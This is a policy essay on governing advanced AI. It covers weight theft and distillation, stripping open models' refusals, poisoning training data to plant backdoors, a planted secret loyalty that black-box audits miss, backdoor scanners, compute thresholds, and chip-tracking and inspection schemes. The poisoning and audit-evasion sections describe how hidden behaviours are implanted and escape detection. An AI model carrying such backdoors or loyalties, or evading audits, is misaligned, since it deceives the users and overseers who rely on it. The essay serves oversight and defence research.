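A thief could steal a company's model before open models catch up with it. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each is a file of 1,000 gigabytes, which could be copied over a connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two hours. Companies can slow this down by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, as Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was doing. At a hundredth of a gigabit per second, the copy would take about nine days, and security staff would have a much better chance of noticing.

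People with permission to hold the weights can also leak them. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. A government that stole a model, however, would have good reason to keep it secret, so the theft might help a rival army long before it helped criminals.

A rival can distil a model through ordinary customer accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a volume that could pass for a busy customer's. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was an "illegal distillation"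 of two American models. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios.

These are accusations, one of them by a competitor, and they don't establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. A company that distills a model still needs chips, engineers and a base model of its own. But distillation makes it harder to keep an ability inside a closed model, because a company can't sell the model's answers without giving rivals something to train on. Distillation is also hard to prohibit. Using false accounts breaks the seller's terms and may be fraud, but a customer who opens an account honestly and then trains on the answers has arguably only broken a contract, and the seller would have to sue in the customer's country.

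### Removing safeguards

The refusals that a developer trains into an open model are often easy to reverse, according to AISI. Its testers met only occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro and easily got past them.

Some open models can be misused with hardly any modification. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit group SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks it was given. CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although it seemed harder to trick than some other Chinese open models. A law against removing safeguards would have little effect on a model that has almost none, so legislators would also have to require developers to add them.

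Researchers have tried to build models whose safeguards survive retraining. Early methods were meant to lock in refusals after the model had learned everything else, but other researchers soon broke several of them by changing the retraining settings. A more promising method leaves out the dangerous knowledge from the start. In August 2025, a team from AISI and the research group EleutherAI removed documents on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject, and the filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated tests.

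That is a real improvement, but training on 300 million tokens takes little computing. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, it requires about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take the 16 unmonitored H100s in the earlier examples roughly half an hour. Finding that much relevant text would be harder. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool.

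Moonshot applied a similar idea to a leading model. It removed hacking-related data from the material used to develop Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming material, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a version without the precautions. That is a modest reduction, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology because a programmer who knows how to repair a flaw knows much of what an attacker needs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with further training. K3's weights were already public, so anyone who disliked the precautions could start from K3 instead.

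### How little poisoned data it takes

Unlike someone who removes a model's safeguards, a developer that trains on poisoned data does not know how it is changing the model. Everyone who downloads or rents the model also gets the hidden behaviour.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned text it takes to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked in models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

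Inspecting the training data would rarely catch 250 poisoned documents. If the average document were 1,000 tokens long, the largest model's training data would contain about 260 million documents, and an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of finding even one of the poisoned ones. Nuclear inspectors can rely on sampling because a thief needs kilograms of plutonium, but a poisoner would need only about one document in a million.

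The planted behaviour in that experiment was harmless, since the model merely produced nonsense when it met a certain cue. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour, in which a model working as an agent runs an attacker's command. The behaviour survived clean later training. In the most successful version, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93 per cent of the test requests, compared with 13 per cent for the smallest, with 600 million weights.

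These rates came from poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training text, or about 100 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents contained only about 420,000. The attack still sometimes worked with close to 420,000 poisoned tokens, but far less reliably.

Researchers have not settled whether larger models are more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for a different kind of corruption, a bias towards one answer over another. After later training, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the bias and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The difference could arise because a bias shows up in ordinary answers, where later training can correct it, while a behaviour triggered by a rare cue may never come up. All these models were far smaller than the ones companies sell, so both results are little evidence about a model with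 a trillion weights.

### What inspecting the weights can reveal

An inspector who can only ask a model questions may learn very little. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers planted a secret loyalty in models with up to 32 billion weights, then questioned the models to try to find it. None of five standard techniques detected it unless the auditors already knew whom the model served. Auditors who suspected a particular executive could test for loyalty to him, but without a suspect they would have to guess whom to test for.

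Access to a model's weights helps in detecting backdoors, at least in small models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for signs of a hidden cue, such as a model's tendency to repeat fragments of the text that poisoned it. The scanner worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and raised few false alarms. It works best when the cue always produces the same response, and might miss a coding agent that plants a different flaw each time, as in Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical case.

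Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read part of the cue that triggers a model's hidden behaviour from the weights, without running the model. The method compares a suspect model with the trusted original it was made from. In two small models, it identified part of the cue in all 14 ordinary cases. But an attacker who knew the method could train the model to evade it without weakening the hidden behaviour. A buyer may also lack a trusted original, particularly if the corruption happened during pre-training.

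IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI on hidden behaviours in AI models for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) found that weight analysis worked best on small models and became much less effective on large, complex ones. Searching for the cue that triggers a hidden behaviour was more successful but needed far more computing. Even after finding a hidden behaviour, nobody could be certain of removing it completely without damaging the model.

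Inspection may also have a theoretical limit. Khilar summarises proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who sets the weights directly can hide a behaviour that no practical inspection would find. The proofs do not cover a poisoner, who only supplies text and has to rely on ordinary training to set the weights. So inspection might eventually catch outsiders who poison public data but still miss a skilled insider.

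A law requiring developers to certify that their models have no hidden behaviours would therefore demand something nobody can currently establish. Legislators could more sensibly require records of where the training data came from and who changed the model. A developer can also publish a short code calculated from the weights, like the one proposed for autonomous weapons' records, so that customers can check whether anyone has altered the file since. This protects against tampering on the way to the customer, but not against corruption before the developer calculated the code.

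### Better methods wear away a compute threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers less each year because better training methods achieve the same result with less compute. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, a result that once took *C* FLOP takes *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. At a threefold yearly gain, a result that took 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP three years later.

The best-known estimate of the rate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or fallen about 2.8-fold a year. The plausible range was wide, from five to fourteen months. Over three years, a requirement of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ at the slow end of that range and about 7 × 10²¹ at the fast end. The study's data ended in 2023, before AI did much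 AI research, so the current rate may well be higher.

If the compute needed to match a given model falls to a third each year, then a little over two years after a model only just crosses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match it with 10²⁵ and have no duties under the law. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a fixed threshold also covers more and more companies, because the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. Some researchers therefore want the EU to raise its threshold tenfold, which would spare smaller developers some paperwork but leave even more capable models outside the rules.

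Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep pace with better training methods, but it would become harder to enforce. If efficiency triples each year, a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall below 10²² in a little over four years. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could finish a run of that size in 18 days. Regulators would then have to monitor small companies and university laboratories, or accept that they could no longer prevent the training. Compute thresholds are useful for delaying access to an ability, but they cannot prevent it permanently.

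Regulators also depend on developers to report the figure honestly. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check it, or to tell whether a company had stayed under a threshold through distillation or by dividing the work among several providers.

### Training spread over many sites

Large training runs normally happen in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Being in one place makes the runs easy to notice. Newer methods let several sites train separate copies of the model for a while and then combine them. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that eight groups of chips could train a small model this way while communicating 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality.

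In November 2024 Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion weights on chips spread over three continents. The training processed about a trillion tokens and took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP. In May 2025 the company released INTELLECT-2, an existing open model with 32 billion weights that it had trained further on chips contributed by volunteers. This further training used practice problems, a method that suits scattered machines because most of the work is generating answers, which each site can do by itself.

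These runs were tiny compared with the training of leading models, but they were large enough to undermine a treaty limit. A hundred groups of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft, could together reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days, or 36 if slow connections wasted half their time. The chips would have cost about $50 million in 2025, which is too much for most criminals but affordable for a government. The draft would therefore also ban research on such methods, though the basic ones are already public.

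### When does a modifier become responsible?

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws with specific rules for open models. A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free licence, letting anyone use, change and share them, does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of a very capable open model has the same duties to test it and reduce its risks as the developer of a closed one. But if the European Commission ordered the developer to withdraw the model, copies that other people already had would keep working.

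The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also make someone who modifies another developer's model legally responsible as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that means about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Retraining a model of 100 billion weights to remove its refusals, as in the earlier example, takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than one part in 500,000 of that amount. A person who made the model dangerous in this way would therefore have none of a developer's duties.

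The Commission reasonably wanted to avoid burdening thousands of small companies that adapt models for customer service or translation. But the compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of what the modification does. A better rule might apply to anyone who knowingly removes safeguards against serious harm and passes on the result, with an exception for security researchers. It would be difficult to enforce because the modifier can publish under a false name. Regulators could place more responsibility on the original developer by requiring it to test an open model after training away its refusals, as a hostile user could.

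### Hosting sites and staged release

Most people get open models from a few large websites, such as Hugging Face, so legislators could put duties on those sites. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site that learns it is storing illegal content must remove it promptly or risk liability. This rule helps only if another law makes the file itself illegal, as British law does for tools designed to make images of child sexual abuse. A general-purpose model with its refusals removed is usually legal to possess.

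When a website removes a model, users who have copies can upload it elsewhere. In 2025 researchers at Oxford counted nearly 35,000 downloadable image models adapted to imitate identifiable people, most of them on a site called Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Civitai banned such models that May under pressure from payment companies. By July, according to the news site 404 Media, users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Removal still makes a model harder for casual users to find, which matters when the typical offender is a teenager with a grudge, but it would hardly delay an organised gang, which can share files directly between computers.

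In a *staged release*, the developer first offers the model through its own servers and watches how people use it, so that it can catch problems before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but planned to publish the weights only eleven days after launch. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Both companies chose their own timetable. A law could set a minimum interval and let a regulator extend it if testers found something serious. Software makers could use the time to repair flaws. A mandatory delay seems the most useful of the legal answers because it applies before the release becomes irreversible, though it would have to bind Chinese developers to make much difference.

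China's government may be moving in that direction. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported warnings from policy analysts that Beijing might soon change its rules. AsiaOne reported that in October the government proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and to restrict exports of AI tools that search for flaws. A capable general-purpose model can do some of both, so the effect on open-weight models would depend largely on whether officials counted publishing a model's weights as an export.

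### Punishing the harmful act instead

Legislators could also leave models unregulated and punish what people do with them. This avoids the problem of defining a dangerous model, doesn't restrict researchers, and works the same way whether the offender used an open model, a stolen one or none. It is probably the best approach for fraud and fake sexual images, since the victims survive and can complain, and the courts already know how to handle such cases.

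Legal liability for misuse works badly when the offender is out of reach or the harm is too great to compensate. The threat of prison would not deter someone willing to die in an epidemic he had started. In those cases, governments can regulate other things the attacker needs. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying, and that check works whichever model gave the advice. Governments have fewer such options against hackers, who need little besides a computer.

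### The case for open release

A ban on open models would sacrifice large benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Its staff can adapt the model to their work, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. In June 2026, for example, an American export order forced Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers, but an open model would have kept working.

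Openness also helps with some of the dangers described above. Microsoft's scanner cannot examine a model whose weights are secret, and AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that nobody else checks. An executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would have far more power if a few companies held all the capable models.

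Companies also have commercial reasons to publish model weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other firms run the model on their own machines and spreads it further than Moonshot could alone. Businesses as well as researchers would therefore resist rules that made publishing costly.

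Most of these benefits don't require the most capable model. A hospital can summarise its records with a model that is a year old. The harder cases are models that would give the public a dangerous ability for the first time. Moonshot makes a similar distinction, saying it does not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But that test compares an open model with the best closed ones, whose owners can still monitor and block their users. As closed models improve, a developer could release a more dangerous open model every few months and still pass the test.

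## Can inspectors check compliance by tracking chips and research?

Most designs for a treaty on advanced AI would have inspectors count chips, because nobody can count the copies of a model. Chips have to be shipped physically, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, running for weeks in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

Few companies can make leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, and that three companies supply the fast memory. A government that wanted a secret supply would have to rebuild much of this chain, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge a covert factory for such chips infeasible today. Engineers know how many operations per second a chip can perform, so negotiators can convert a limit on training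 into a number of chips.

### From the factory to the buyer

A chip registry would give each AI chip a number at the factory and record every later sale and move until somebody scraps it, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of plutonium. Inspectors could then notice a shipment that never arrived, or a data centre with chips missing from its racks. No such registry exists, but Ansari thinks ordinary engineering could produce one. In the older method, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes, employees watched over a production run and followed the crates to their destination, but this is too expensive for millions of chips.

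A registry also depends on buyers giving their true identities. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Even with a correct serial number for every chip, TSMC could have recorded the wrong customer.

After the factory, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is an opportunity for smugglers, as Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

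### Four years of export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which provides some evidence of how well a government can track chips. Tavenner quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are extrapolated from the ten or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, so they depend heavily on a guess about how many remain undiscovered.

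Some known smuggling cases are large. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a March 2026 case involving 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is over $280,000 per chip, so the 600 were probably servers that each hold several chips.

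Trade records can also point to smuggled chips. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. At about $31,000 per chip, the difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100s. Customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government and company records to trace other routes, including purchases by universities.

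Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the company had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

If the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is right, they make up about 2 per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Smuggling on that scale may be tolerable for an export control, which is meant to slow a rival down. It would be much more serious for a treaty that banned large training runs.

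Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without smuggling anything. At the same hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The American rule of November 2026 targets this practice. A treaty could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, but a customer could split a project among several providers so that each saw only a small job.

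The American government also loosened the controls when it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) argues that allowing these sales helps Chinese developers train leading models in the short term without slowing China's effort to make its own chips.

### Measuring where a chip is

American officials have secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate can't follow the chips once somebody unpacks them.

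*Ping-based location verification* uses the chip itself. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company in Singapore buys a chip, and a server in the same city sends the chip a message and receives a reply within 4 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away than it is, but cannot make it seem closer.

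The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that software alone could verify the location of existing kinds of chip. Ansari reports that the think tank estimated the cost at under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. The method would fail if somebody extracted a chip's secret key and put it in another device at the expected address. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The lack of a response would be suspicious, but some lawful data centres keep their machines offline for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, proposes on-site audits for those data centres.

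Feldgoise and two colleagues compared ping-based checks with inspections in person, by post and by video, with companies' inventory software, and with other ways of locating a chip, such as GPS. Only physical inspection and ping-based checks met their four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. Feldgoise still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results in person.

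A chip's location does not show who is using it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore address chip smuggling but not the rental of chips to remote users.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make exporters equip advanced AI chips with a way to detect whether they have been diverted. A House committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*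 (2026). A June text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Negotiators were considering adding the measure to the annual defence bill, which was still unfinished in early December.

Periodic audits at the buyer's premises would also satisfy the bill, so it would not necessarily lead to ping-based checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming could rearrange the chips beforehand. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for the same reason. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, the bill lets companies choose the method. If so, many would probably choose the cheapest.

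The chip industry has said different things in public and in private about whether tracking is possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, was told by Nvidia staff that tracking was feasible, according to Foster. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025, however, the company announced a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a chip was in.

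Cost is unlikely to be the government's main obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require about $12 million in federal spending through 2031, roughly the price of 400 H100s.

### Inside the data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Visits would be the simplest method. An inspector can count machines, compare their numbers with the registry and check the seals on equipment that is meant to be off. Ansari found no technical obstacle to regular visits, but the visits take a lot of labour, and a company could start a forbidden run after the inspector left.

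A power meter at the edge of the site can work continuously and give a rough upper limit on how much computing took place. It cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms.

Inspectors could also look for the constant traffic between machines that most large training runs need, but this signal is getting weaker. In Prime Intellect's training run across three continents, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

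*Workload classification* programs use measurements of power, network traffic and memory use to estimate whether a job is AI training. In tests, they recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. They would still misclassify about 50 in every 1,000 jobs, and nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work.

A more direct approach is *on-chip metering*, in which circuits inside the chip count its operations. The H100 already has such counters, but its engineers built them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's built-in software might alter them. In one proposed design, about 10,000 small security blocks would each hold an allowance of computing and stop part of the chip when it ran out. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up only 0.5 per cent of an H100. No working prototype of this design or its rivals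 has been made public.

The owner of such a chip could take it apart in a laboratory. Ansari expects that a company trying to avoid fees would mostly attack the software, while a government could open chips and edit their circuits. But doing that thousands of times would be very hard, and inspectors who cut open a sample of chips might find the damage. Ansari therefore argues that tampering has to leave evidence but need not be impossible. A back door added to the design at the factory would be worse, because it would be in every chip.

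In another approach, *proof of training*, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals and records the data and code used in between. An inspector picks some of the segments between copies at random, runs them again and checks that the results match the saved weights. If a developer had faked 5 per cent of the segments, an inspector who repeated 60 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one fake. The inspector would have to repeat them on a computer that both sides trusted, and existing methods are neither provably secure nor ready for leading models. A developer could also leave a whole run out of the records, so the inspector would still have to account for every chip.

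### Which checks are ready?

Ansari reviewed research published from 2022 to 2026 and rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce limits on compute, with ratings from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He also judged how well each method suited national laws, agreements between two countries, treaties with many members and voluntary schemes. The table shows his ratings for the checks described above.

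| Check | Readiness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Now | Treaties |
| Power monitoring | Now, for rough detection | Treaties |
| Workload classification | Now, if the operator cooperates | National laws |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | National laws |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Treaties |
| Ping-based location | Near-term | Two-country agreements |
| On-chip metering | Needs research | Treaties |
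| Proof of training | Needs research | Treaties |

Ansari concludes that the checks most useful for a treaty are the least mature. His own ratings suggest a slightly more hopeful picture, because inspectors could visit sites and measure power today. Under a treaty signed soon, inspectors could establish where the declared chips were and whether they were running, but not reliably what they were computing, which a limit on training mainly depends on.

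On-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began in 2026, that point would come between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari fears that chipmaking could have spread to more countries by then, so that no small group of governments could require the new circuits. These ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and secret projects at chip companies may be further along.

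### How many hidden chips would matter?

Koopmanschap and Barten looked at eight proposals for international agreements and asked where checking would fail as violations required less compute. They think inspectors could control declared sites, since they could cut the power as a last resort. They also think governments could keep new chips from going missing, because so few factories make them. The second conclusion depends on full tracking from factory to data centre, which no country has yet, and the smuggling figures show how chips disappear without it.

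They expect the search for chips already hidden to fail first. By their account, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and further work could probably trace much of the rest. That would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look odd beside such a small building. In a 2025 test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out the existence of even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is trying to hide it.

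The number of hidden chips needed to finish a training run forbidden by treaty in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, depends on how many operations each chip can perform. At 40 per cent utilisation, as in the earlier examples, one H100 would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time.

The ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to about 320 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also list higher limits from Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

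| Ban starts at | Proposed by | H100s needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 320 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 320,000 | 320 megawatts |

Under the strictest limit, a violator could carry out a banned training run with only one in every 1,400 of the chips that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. With a single container of 100 chips, the run would take under ten months. Satellites would not find either site. If the ban started at 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator would need a power supply that is very hard to hide, but companies could legally train models with almost ten times the compute of California's threshold.

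A limit that is easy to check permits the most powerful models, while a much safer limit is nearly impossible to check by looking for buildings. A single run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would not be a disaster with today's methods, since dozens of existing models have used that much. The strict limit would still keep cheaters from going much further. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, the size at which satellites start to detect sites reliably, could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, well below what leading models use.

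These estimates cover only specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out the graphics chips in home computers, legal and political obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's policing.

### Checking limits on research

The draft by Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes AI more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with such a ban. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for watching organisations that have declared themselves, five for monitoring how declared chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher ranks the measures within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. Most of the measures are untested for this purpose.

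Much research needs very little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024, took fewer than eight H100s, or the equivalent, to develop. The draft would let people keep twice that many without monitoring. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want a bigger computer. Inspectors could catch the group at that point if they reviewed the code of every large training run at monitored sites for methods that nobody had used before the ban.

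*Whistleblowers* would be among the cheapest sources of information and would intrude least on people who obey the rules. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who report financial fraud. Such rewards would probably work well at a private company, where a disgruntled engineer has a lot to gain, but less well in a secret state project that chose its staff for loyalty. The first senior defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, left about sixteen years after it began. AI is also doing more and more of the research, so a future project might have very few people who could report it.

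*Intelligence gathering* can uncover violations even if no insider comes forward. Agencies can intercept messages, trace payments for rented chips and notice when known researchers change jobs or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are able to advance leading AI, few enough for agencies to watch many of them. But agencies make mistakes, as they did about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. They also often can't show their evidence without exposing a source, and an accusation that other countries can't examine is a poor basis for acting against a treaty member.

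*Code review* suits declared organisations. An AI system would read all of a company's code and experiment records and report only whether it had found banned research, so that no foreign inspector saw the rest. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs. Scher notes that inspectors would have to be sure that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. The system would also have to apply the draft's unclear distinction between banned and permitted research, which is harder than finding a bug.

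Code review would therefore mostly restrain companies that have already agreed to inspection, while detecting a secret government project would depend on informants and spies. Scher regards hidden data centres as the hardest problem, especially once AI can do research without human experts. Banning the research might still slow it greatly. Scher guesses that effort on leading AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

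### What inspection costs in secrets and sovereignty

Checks that reveal more about compliance usually also reveal more of a company's other information. A power meter outside the fence shows an inspector how much electricity a company uses. Proof of how a model was trained could expose the company's model weights, data and methods, which may be worth billions and which a rival government would want. Secure areas inside chips could in principle run the check and release only a yes or a no. Ansari reports that on current AI chips they work for one chip at a time, whereas a leading model trains on thousands.

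Some designs would also let an outside authority slow down or disable a chip that it could not locate, or whose licence it had not renewed. Since American companies design most advanced AI chips, other countries would be giving the US government the power to slow down or disable computers that their banks and hospitals rely on. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no such power over reactors. Ansari mentions a proposal to require the consent of several governments before anyone used this power, but nobody has worked it out in detail.

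Nvidia campaigns against the Chip Security Act with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill's text says it does not require a kill switch. That is a fair reply about the bill, but foreign buyers may still worry about what a later law could add. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in one of its chips, which Nvidia denied installing. Buyers who distrust American chips have a reason to choose Chinese ones, which would not report to an American server.

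Checks on research would burden individuals more than companies. Interviews, monitored work computers and home searches could help inspectors, but Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Embedded auditors are more familiar. American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and those inspectors monitor the plant rather than its engineers' private lives.

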